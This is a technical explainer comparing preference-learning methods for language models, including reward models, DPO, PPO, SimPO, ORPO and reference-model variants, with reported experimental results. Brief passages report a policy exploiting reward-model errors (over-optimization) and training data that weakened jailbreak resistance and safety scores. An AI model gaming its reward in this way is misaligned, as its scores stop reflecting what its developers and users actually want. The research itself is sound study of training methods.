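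The later Olmo 3 family of open models was also trained on pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. This method is now the obvious place to start for a team with prompts but no feedback. That narrows KTO's use to feedback that no pair of small models can imitate, such as a product's users rejecting an answer. A model trained on these pairs also picks up any other differences between the two models that wrote them. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion one, and after the Tülu model was trained on their pairs, its average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7.

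## Is a separate reward model necessary?

A reward model can score responses that no labeler has read, but so can DPO's implicit reward. A separate reward model is therefore worth training only if it scores these responses better or leads to a better policy.

### What developers use reward models for

Reward models have uses besides PPO, including labeling pairs for methods like DPO, filtering training data and picking the best of several sampled answers (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*). In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from a 13-billion-parameter SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. On benchmarks that call for long answers, this raised the average score by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter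 one, without changing the policy.

A reward model also lets a developer train on prompts that nobody has labeled, whereas DPO needs two judged responses for each prompt. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on the questions from GSM8K's training set, and with a 70-billion-parameter reward model the policy's accuracy rose from 46% to 62%.

Finally, a developer can test a separate reward model before any policy learns from it, for example on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs in which the better response is known. DPO's implicit reward develops only as the policy trains, so by the time a developer can test it, any bad preference is already part of the model's behavior.

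### What the equivalence argument assumes

In theory, a separate reward model is redundant, because every reward function is equivalent to some policy's implicit reward. This holds only if the policy can represent the optimum exactly and there are enough comparisons to determine that optimum, covering the responses the policy might give.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate the coverage problem with three possible responses and a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The reference model gives these two 50% each. If the policy gives them probabilities *a* and *b*, the DPO loss is

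$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss is zero whenever *b* is zero and *a* is not. A policy that gives the first response a probability of 10% and the third 90% therefore has the same loss as a policy that always produces the first, even though nobody has judged the third.

PPO can't end up with that policy, because the reference model never produces the third response and the optimal policy only rescales the reference model's probabilities. But a reference probability of zero also violates a condition of DPO's proof. If the third response had even a tiny probability, the single comparison wouldn't constrain its reward either, so a reward model could score it highly by accident.

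Xu and colleagues accept that reward models make such errors, but they see an advantage in PPO because it samples responses that the preference data doesn't cover and applies the KL penalty to them during training. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO and the reward model both overrated some of these uncovered responses. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare.

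According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the equivalence also depends on the quality of the reference model. Let $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and let $\Delta r$ be the true reward gap. The optimal policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one only if

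$$\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy no longer makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one once the reference model makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as likely. A difference in length can produce this ratio, because longer responses have lower total probability. If each token lowers the log-probability by 1.5 on average, a chosen response only seven tokens longer than the rejected one is enough.

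When the condition fails, the DPO loss can keep falling while the policy still favors the rejected response. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimize different objectives. This is a poor argument for a separate reward model because, as they acknowledge, RLHF's optimum favors the rejected response in the same cases. DPO's derivation also uses only reward differences, and the formula for them holds even when the condition fails.

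Yang and colleagues propose extra constraints on the objective, and one version of their method needs no reward model. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit under fairly mild assumptions. A DPO-type loss that improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. Their alternative also has no separate reward model.

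### Tests on unfamiliar responses

Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would generalize to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) gave an early answer in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model on the same preference data, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the two were about even, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. But the differences were small, with the implicit reward's accuracy 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

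Even a small difference between explicit and implicit rewards can matter if the reward then labels new training data. After ordinary DPO, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on newly generated responses. The win rate rose to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labeled the responses and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

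To find the cause of the gap, Razin and colleagues trained both rewards from the same initial language model, with the same pairs and the same loss, so that only the calculation of the reward differed. An explicit reward model applies one linear layer to the network's hidden representation of the whole response, a vector that encodes much of the response's meaning. The implicit reward instead adds up the log-ratios of the individual tokens.

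Suppose that only the last layer is trainable. One training step on a pair then changes the explicit reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to the inner product

$$\big\langle\, h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\,\big\rangle$$

where *h* is the hidden representation. The reward goes up if the other response is more like the chosen one than the rejected one in this sense, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should benefit even if it shares no words with it.

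The corresponding formula for the implicit reward has an extra coefficient for each pair of tokens, one from each response. This coefficient is positive when the tokens are the same. It can be negative when they are different but interchangeable, because making one word more likely leaves less probability for its synonyms. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one.

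To show the effect, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree and four rejected responses that disagree. Both kinds of reward learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models still made no mistakes, while the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so training had reversed the implicit reward's ranking of the paraphrases.

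Real preference data gave a more mixed result. The table shows ranking accuracy, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
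| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different math set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward performed close to chance on a second set of math problems, which supports the token-based explanation. But after training on chat data, it judged math and code about 10 points better than the explicit models did, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. They also found a gap of more than 10 points on held-out chat data, where Lin and colleagues found almost none, so the size of the gap depends on the setup.

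Razin and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gap, and neither accounted for it. In one test, they gave explicit reward models the hidden representations of all the intermediate tokens. In the other, they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

These accuracies matter directly to anyone who wants to score new responses. A developer who runs DPO once on a fixed dataset never uses the implicit reward that way, so the quality of the resulting policy is a better test for them.

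### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on dialogue, safety and code, using Llama 2 7B and Code Llama models of up to 34 billion parameters. On the dialogue task, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answer won 42% of comparisons and DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties.

The gap was initially much larger on the safety task, where PPO's answers were safe 99.5% of the time and DPO's only 55.4%. Part of the gap came from a mismatch between the SFT model and the preference data, and further SFT on safe responses from the dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. It rose to 95.8% when Xu and colleagues also removed noisy pairs, in which both responses had the same safety label. Repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, labeled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, though PPO's answers were still more helpful.

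On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, each model could make ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,000 attempts. The 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. The DPO model wrote meaningless code and solved none. However, PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, not from a learned reward model. The result is therefore strong evidence only for reinforcement learning with a nearly perfect reward.

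PPO also needed careful tuning. On the easiest problems in APPS, another coding benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the SFT model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. The score reached 44.4% only after Xu and colleagues normalized the advantages (the estimates of how much better than expected each response was), used much larger batches and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy. A team without time for this tuning could easily have concluded that DPO was better.

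Ivison and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Tülu 2 13B on five preference datasets, using the same labeled pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

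They then kept the PPO prompts fixed and changed only the reward model. The best-of-16 column shows the gain from using the reward model to pick the best of 16 samples, and the last two columns show the policy's scores after PPO. DPO on the same UltraFeedback data averaged 61.0.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K | Average, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
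| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst policy of the four. A benchmark like this can identify a bad reward model, but it is a poor guide for choosing among good ones. The larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback did help, mostly in math. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

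Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward model, since PPO also trains on fresh samples and DPO does not. Together they show that the full classic RLHF pipeline outperformed DPO in 2024, slightly on general chat and by a large margin where the reward was reliable.

### When each route should win

Theory can separate the effects that these experiments mix. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when a network cannot represent what it has to learn. They assumed unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judged each policy by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

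| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model is too weak to represent the true reward, RLHF optimizes the wrong target, while DPO can still learn the optimal policy from the comparisons. If the policy network is too weak to represent the optimal policy, RLHF still finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO may find a worse one. If both are too weak but can represent exactly the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well.

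Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the weaker of two networks of the same size, because it has the harder target. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so it must know after each token how well the response is likely to turn out. For a partial response $y_{\le t}$, the quantity it has to learn works out to

$$q^*(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

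The average covers all the ways the reference model might finish the response. Before the first token, this quantity is the β log *Z*(*x*) that cancels in DPO's derivation, but the policy still has to learn its counterpart at every later token. Even if the true reward is simple, this quantity may be complicated because it also depends on the reference model's behavior.

When data is limited, a separate reward model has a further advantage if the reward is simple. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which only *k* of *d* features affect part of the reward. From *n* comparisons, a reward model can reach an error of order *k* log *d* / *n*, whereas DPO's error is at least of order *d* / *n*. They cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough for an effective reward model. With 4,096 features, that would put the reward model's error at roughly 35% to 62% of DPO's,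 ignoring constant factors. This benefit is moderate, and the proof relies on a training method that looks for a sparse solution, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do.

They checked the theory on GPT-2 Large, with a public harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they severely weakened the reward model. When they cut the training data from 9,000 pairs towards 1,000, explicit reward models ranked responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward.

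Shi and colleagues attribute the original DPO results to a weak reward model. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the sentiment experiment DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers another reason why a reward model might be easier to learn than a policy: judging a response is often easier than writing one. Training a reward model adds no information about preferences beyond what the comparisons contain and, if anything, should lose some. On the paper's account, it can still help because a developer can learn a fairly simple judge from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple judges.

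Some researchers had used the same idea to explain why DPO's implicit reward ranks responses less accurately, since one model has to both score responses and write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on correct and incorrect routes, a 1-billion-parameter model failed to write a single correct route, but its implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

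A model can rank answers well and still almost never write a correct one, because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model, not the probability itself. With β = 0.1, a reward margin of 0.5 requires a correct answer to become only about 150 times as likely relative to the incorrect ones. If the reference model had one chance in a trillion of writing a correct answer, the trained model's chance would still be negligible after that increase.

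Razin and colleagues point out that their result concerns only the accuracy of the reward. The difference between judging responses and generating them may still explain why DPO's policies do worse than PPO's. The Hamiltonian model is an extreme example, since it judges responses well but is hopeless at generating them.

### The errors a reward model inherits

Training a separate reward model does not correct the labels. Ivison and colleagues trained on comparisons from volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and suspected that these volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. The SFT model scored 91.8 on safety. DPO on this data lowered the score to 67.3, while PPO with a reward model trained on the same data lowered it less, to 79.4.

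PPO can also exploit a reward model by finding responses that score well for reasons no labeler would endorse. Xu and colleagues trace this to comparisons that cover too few kinds of responses, and the same gap causes DPO's trouble with responses the comparisons don't cover. But because PPO searches for high scores, it can over-optimize by exploiting reward model errors that a fixed dataset would never have exposed.

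Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data cause related problems. With Ivison and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on UltraFeedback, running PPO on math prompts led to worse math results than running it on UltraFeedback prompts. A developer who plans to train on new kinds of prompts therefore needs a reward model trained on similar ones, or a different source of reward.

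### Judges and tests in place of a trained reward model

A strong language model can supply the preference judgments. According to Lambert, most modern DPO runs use preference labels from such a model, and these work as well as human labels. A team that trains once on a fixed dataset can pay for the judgments up front and never train a reward model. Reinforcement learning needs a new judgment for every rollout, so the cost of using a large judge grows with the length of the run. This makes a smaller trained reward model more attractive.

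A model can be both a judge and a reward model. Some developers train a language model to answer whether a response is good and use its probability of answering "Yes" as the reward. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also hold for this type. Nvidia scored the preference data for Nemotron 3 with a reward model that writes out its judgments.

A developer needs neither a reward model nor preference comparisons when a program can check the answer, as with code that has tests or math problems with known solutions. For coding tasks, Xu and colleagues gave a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. No reward model had to generalize from old comparisons to new programs, so the main remaining risk was that the tests were incomplete. But this kind of check measures only correctness, not whether an explanation is clear or a refusal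 is justified.

A trained reward model is therefore most useful to developers who work on open-ended tasks and need to score many new responses, whether for reinforcement learning, further rounds of DPO or picking the best of several answers. They should generally train an explicit one on their comparisons instead of reusing a DPO model's implicit reward, unless the implicit reward does better in tests on their own data. Razin and colleagues' results for chat-trained models on math and code suggest that it sometimes will. A small team with a fixed set of good preference pairs can leave the reward model out. In 2024, doing so would have lowered its scores on general chat benchmarks by about a point.

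## Is a frozen reference model necessary?

DPO drops the reward model but still uses two networks during training, the policy and a frozen copy of its starting point. ORPO and SimPO, both from 2024, remove the frozen copy. Doing so saves less memory than it might seem, and it changes which pairs count as correctly ordered under the loss.

### What the reference does in the DPO loss

Let $\delta_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and let $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same gap under the reference model. The margin in the DPO loss is then

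$$m_\theta = \beta\,(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference model's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses is fixed during training, so it affects only the size of a pair's update, not its direction. The update shrinks as the policy's gap grows beyond the reference's. Each response's probability under the reference model serves as its baseline, and the loss depends on how the policy's probabilities change from those baselines rather than on how high they are.

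Log-probability needs a baseline because it depends on much more than a response's quality. Long responses have lower totals than short ones, and rare names or unusual code lower the total further. In the running example, the reference model gives the 20-token chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the 40-token rejected response −60. The chosen response therefore starts training with a lead of 20, mostly because it is shorter. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes that lead.

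### What the reference costs

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 GB of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model. The higher figure corresponds to the usual 2 bytes per parameter. The policy in training needs about 1,120 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so even at 140 GB the reference accounts for only about 11% of the total. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured nearly the same share in *SimPO*. When they trained Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO used about 10% less memory per GPU and took about 20% less time than an ordinary implementation of DPO.

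Removing the reference model saves time by eliminating the forward passes that compute its log-probabilities. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, count two forward passes per pair without a reference and four with one. I estimate that the reference accounts for only about a quarter of DPO's total computation, because the policy also needs backward passes to compute gradients, and these take roughly twice as much computation as forward passes.

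Caching the reference log-probabilities before training removes the need to keep the reference model in memory and doesn't change the loss. For the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, the two stored numbers per pair take up less than half a megabyte. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use this way, but say this was not standard practice in 2024. Caching saves computation only if training goes over the data more than once, since a single pass needs the same reference calculations either way. It also requires a fixed dataset and a fixed reference, so it doesn't help with responses generated during training. Developers who train with LoRA don't need a second copy of the model even without caching.

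### How SimPO scores a response

The simplest way to remove the reference from DPO is to pretend that it gives every response the same probability. The reference gap is then zero, and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\delta_\theta)$. This also changes the objective behind the loss. For a uniform distribution *u* over *N* possible responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u) = \log N - H(\pi)$$

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Penalizing distance from a uniform reference therefore amounts to rewarding entropy. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, start from reward plus entropy and repeat the DPO derivation. The optimal policy is now proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and *Z*(*x*) cancels as before. But the optimum no longer contains a language model's sense of what fluent text looks like. If the reward did not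 distinguish gibberish from a good answer, the optimal policy would make them equally likely.

SimPO adds length normalization to this loss by dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, $|y|$, so that the score is an average per token. Without this step, a chosen response that is longer than the rejected one starts with a much lower score, and training has to inflate its token probabilities to compensate. Meng and colleagues also argue that the average is close to the quantity that guides generation, whereas DPO's log-ratio depends on a reference model that isn't used in generation.

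The other addition is a target margin γ, by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. If $a_\theta(y)$ is the average log-probability per token, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big)$$

The margin replaces DPO's term $\beta\,\delta_{\text{ref}}$ but is the same for every pair. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen response reaches the target when its average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's, which makes its typical token about 1.65 times as likely. SimPO's β only scales the scores and does not penalize drift, so the recommended values of 2 to 2.5 are not comparable with DPO's 0.1. Çağatan and Akgün stress that length normalization and the margin are practical additions that don't follow from their derivation.

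### How ORPO and CPO use imitation

ORPO folds preference training into SFT, so there is no separate SFT checkpoint to freeze. When Hong and colleagues used ordinary SFT to train the 350-million-parameter OPT model on only the chosen responses from a dialogue dataset, the log-probability of the rejected responses rose too, because imitation teaches the general form of an answer, which good and bad answers share. They therefore added a term to the SFT loss that penalizes the rejected response.

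ORPO first converts the average log-probability into a typical probability per token, *P*, and then into odds:

$$P_\theta(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x) \;-\; \lambda\,\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

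The loss adds a preference term, weighted by λ, to the SFT term. The preference term shrinks as the odds ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one increases. Its gradient weight is 1/(1 + odds ratio), so the weight is close to 1 when the policy strongly favors the rejected response and close to 0 when it strongly favors the chosen one.

When Hong and colleagues tried a plain ratio of probabilities instead of odds, the rejected responses' log-probability quickly fell below −4. With odds, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit. For any two probabilities, the log odds ratio is at least as large in size as the log probability ratio, so the loss can fall without pushing the rejected response down as hard. This gentler push matters more for a model that is still learning to answer in the right form. The difference between the ratios is small at low probabilities. For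 values of 0.15 and 0.21, the log odds ratio is about 0.43 in size and the log probability ratio is about 0.35.

The SFT term also helps stabilize training, as a reference model would, because it directly opposes any fall in the chosen response's probability. In tests on Mistral 7B with λ = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones did not become less likely. With λ = 1, both became less likely while the gap between them grew. The λ = 1 model was worse at extraction, math and reasoning but better at roleplay and the humanities.

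Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), an early 2024 method for machine translation, also includes an SFT term. Its preference term is DPO's loss with a uniform reference and no length normalization.

### One pair under five losses

The running example shows how much the choice of score matters. The policy now gives the chosen response a log-probability of −38 over 20 tokens (−1.9 per token) and the rejected response −62 over 40 tokens (−1.55 per token). Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model but divides each log-ratio by the response's length. For CPO and ORPO, the table gives only the preference term. The lead is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, before any target margin.

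| Loss | Chosen score | Rejected score | Lead | Loss value | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Length-normalized DPO, β = 2 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.30 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| CPO, β = 0.1 | −3.80 | −6.20 | +2.40 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | −3.80 | −3.10 | −0.70 | 1.87 | 0.85 |
| ORPO | −1.74 | −1.31 | −0.43 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

CPO's preference loss on this pair is already close to zero, mainly because the chosen response is shorter. DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered, while SimPO and ORPO count it as wrongly ordered because the rejected response is still more likely per token. Length normalization alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since length-normalized DPO also counts the pair as correctly ordered. Under the reference model, the rejected response's log-probability per token was 0.5 higher than the chosen response's,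 and training has reduced that gap to 0.35. DPO measures the change from the reference model, while SimPO and ORPO measure the gap that remains.

DPO's implicit reward and average log-probability often rank a pair of responses differently. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ordered correctly, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability.

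DPO's criterion is more useful when predictable wording is a poor guide to quality. A correct answer that names an obscure drug may always be less predictable per token than a padded answer full of stock phrases, and there is little point in training until the correct answer becomes the more predictable one. DPO's criterion is also safer when some labels are wrong, because a mislabeled pair loses influence once the policy has moved some way toward the wrong label, even if the policy still ranks the two responses correctly.

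SimPO's comparison is more useful when the model could easily have written either response, for instance because both are its own samples. If the rejected style still has the higher average log-probability after training, the model has not fully learned the preference. But in ordinary sampling, the chance of producing a particular response depends on its total log-probability, not the average. By that measure, the policy is about 26 billion times as likely to write this chosen response as this rejected one.

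### The original results

Hong and colleagues reported large gains for ORPO, partly against weak baselines. On AlpacaEval 2, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 won 6.35% of comparisons after ORPO and 0.78% after SFT and DPO. The Llama 2 model they trained with SFT and DPO wrote answers they could not evaluate. Zephyr β, a public Mistral 7B model trained with SFT and DPO, is a better comparison. It scored 10.99%, while their best Mistral model trained with ORPO scored 12.20%. With a reward model as judge, ORPO's win rate over DPO on the dialogue dataset rose from 41.7% for a 125-million-parameter OPT model to 70.9% for a 1.3-billion-parameter one.

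Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and compared the methods in four settings. For the "Base" models, they ran SFT and then trained on UltraFeedback. For the "Instruct" models, they started from the public chat versions, sampled five answers per prompt, and used a small reward model to pick the best and worst answers for each pair. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

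| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | ORPO | SimPO | GSM8K: before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 42.2 | 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 64.6 | 50.7 |

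SimPO led on chat in every setting, scoring about 4 to 6 points higher than DPO. That gap is larger than chance variation between runs would explain. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained SimPO on Mistral 7B with three random seeds and got an average of 31.4 ± 1.4. But SimPO has not always beaten DPO in later comparisons.

SimPO did less well on math. It lowered GSM8K accuracy in all four settings and scored 5 to 7 points below DPO in two of them. Cho and colleagues also found that SimPO scored lower than DPO on GSM8K, with 36.6 against 41.8 for Mistral and 53.0 against 55.5 for Llama 3. ORPO had the best math scores of the three methods in three settings, and Meng and colleagues attribute this largely to its SFT loss. They started ORPO from an SFT checkpoint because this worked better than starting from the base model, so these scores do not show how it performs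 as a one-stage method.

CPO scored below DPO on both Mistral models, with length-controlled win rates of 9.8% and 23.8%. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that does not correct for length, it beat SimPO on Mistral Instruct by 22.6% to 21.0%. Its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's.

The ablations show that length normalization is essential to SimPO. Without it, the models produced long, repetitive text, and the win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral Instruct, well below DPO in both cases. Setting γ to zero lowered the win rates less, to 16.8% and 30.9%, both still above DPO.

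DPO works without explicit length normalization because the reference model partly corrects for length. Meng and colleagues found that the correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with it. A developer who wants a stronger correction can therefore normalize DPO's log-ratios by length and keep the reference model.

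### Where the reference is harder to replace

SimPO's success on fixed datasets does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using freshly sampled responses and a reward model. In some runs, they replaced the usual KL penalty with a length-normalized entropy bonus, the online counterpart of SimPO's objective. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, these runs without a reference model over-optimized at every size, whereas training with the KL penalty worked well.

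Lowering the learning rate tenfold stabilized the smallest and largest models. The middle model, with 2.8 billion parameters, still did worse than its SFT starting point in every entropy run, even at half the reduced rate. The 1-billion-parameter model did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the bonus doesn't explain the stable runs. Each configuration had only one run, so the middle model's odd result may be due to chance. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids these failures because its fixed dataset and target margin limit what the policy can exploit.

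Even on a fixed dataset, dropping the reference means more tuning, because a single constant, γ, has to replace a separate baseline for each pair. The best γ in Meng and colleagues' four settings ranged from 0.3 to 1.6, and the best learning rate varied by a factor of three. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of γ on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. When the training pairs had small score gaps, the win rate was 3.2% with γ = 6, 46.9% with γ = 3 and 49.5% with γ = 1. With large gaps, it stayed between 30% and 32%. A γ of 6 is far outside the recommended range of 0.5 to 1.5, so a developer who follows the recommendation is unlikely to see such a severe drop.

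Fan and colleagues replace the difference between the two average log-probabilities with a ratio between −1 and 1. They compute the starting model's ratios on the dataset and set the target from their distribution, often near the 90th to 95th percentile. Their method needs no reference model during training, but it still uses the starting model to decide how much separation to aim for.

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) keeps the reference log-probabilities and reports that its method is less sensitive to β than DPO or SimPO. However, it varies β only between 0.01 and 0.5, far below the range recommended for SimPO.

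### Updating or correcting the reference

Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) keeps a reference model but updates it during training to follow the policy. If the reference in the running example became a copy of the current policy, the pair's margin would drop from 0.4 to 0 and its loss would return to 0.69. Training would then widen the margin again, measured from the new reference. This lets the policy move further from its starting point while keeping a baseline for each pair, but the developer can no longer compute all the reference log-probabilities in advance.

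Hybrid-DPO keeps the reference frozen but ignores it on some pairs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, designed it for pairs on which the reference model prefers the rejected response. Suppose the reference gap is −30, the policy's gap is −10 and β is 0.1. DPO's margin is +2, so the pair's gradient weight has fallen to 0.12, although the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. They call this premature satisfaction. Hybrid-DPO replaces any negative reference gap with zero:

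$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hybrid-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\delta_\theta - \max\{0,\,\delta_{\text{ref}}\})\big)$$

In this case, the margin becomes −1 and the gradient weight rises to 0.73. When the reference prefers the chosen response, the loss is identical to DPO's. The paper abbreviates the method as HyPO. Hybrid Preference Optimization, an earlier and unrelated method with the same abbreviation, combines a DPO-style loss on fixed pairs with a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples.

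In a test on Llama 3 8B with the same starting checkpoint and settings, Hybrid-DPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons. The share of evaluation pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. Training time was about the same.

The paper's headline results also use a reference model already trained with SimPO and an extra margin that applies to every pair. The table separates these two changes from the basic method. Each figure averages the raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3 8B Base and Instruct.

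| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 32.1 |
| SimPO | 36.5 |
| Hybrid-DPO, correction only | 36.8 |
| TR-DPO | 37.9 |
| Hybrid-DPO with SimPO-trained reference and extra margin | 41.0 |

The correction alone accounts for about half of the gain over DPO and is enough to match SimPO. The full version is clearly better, but it first requires a SimPO run to produce the reference. TR-DPO's small lead over SimPO does not extend to the Mistral models, where its length-controlled win rates were 24.9% and 36.5%, compared with SimPO's 27.3% and 38.4%.

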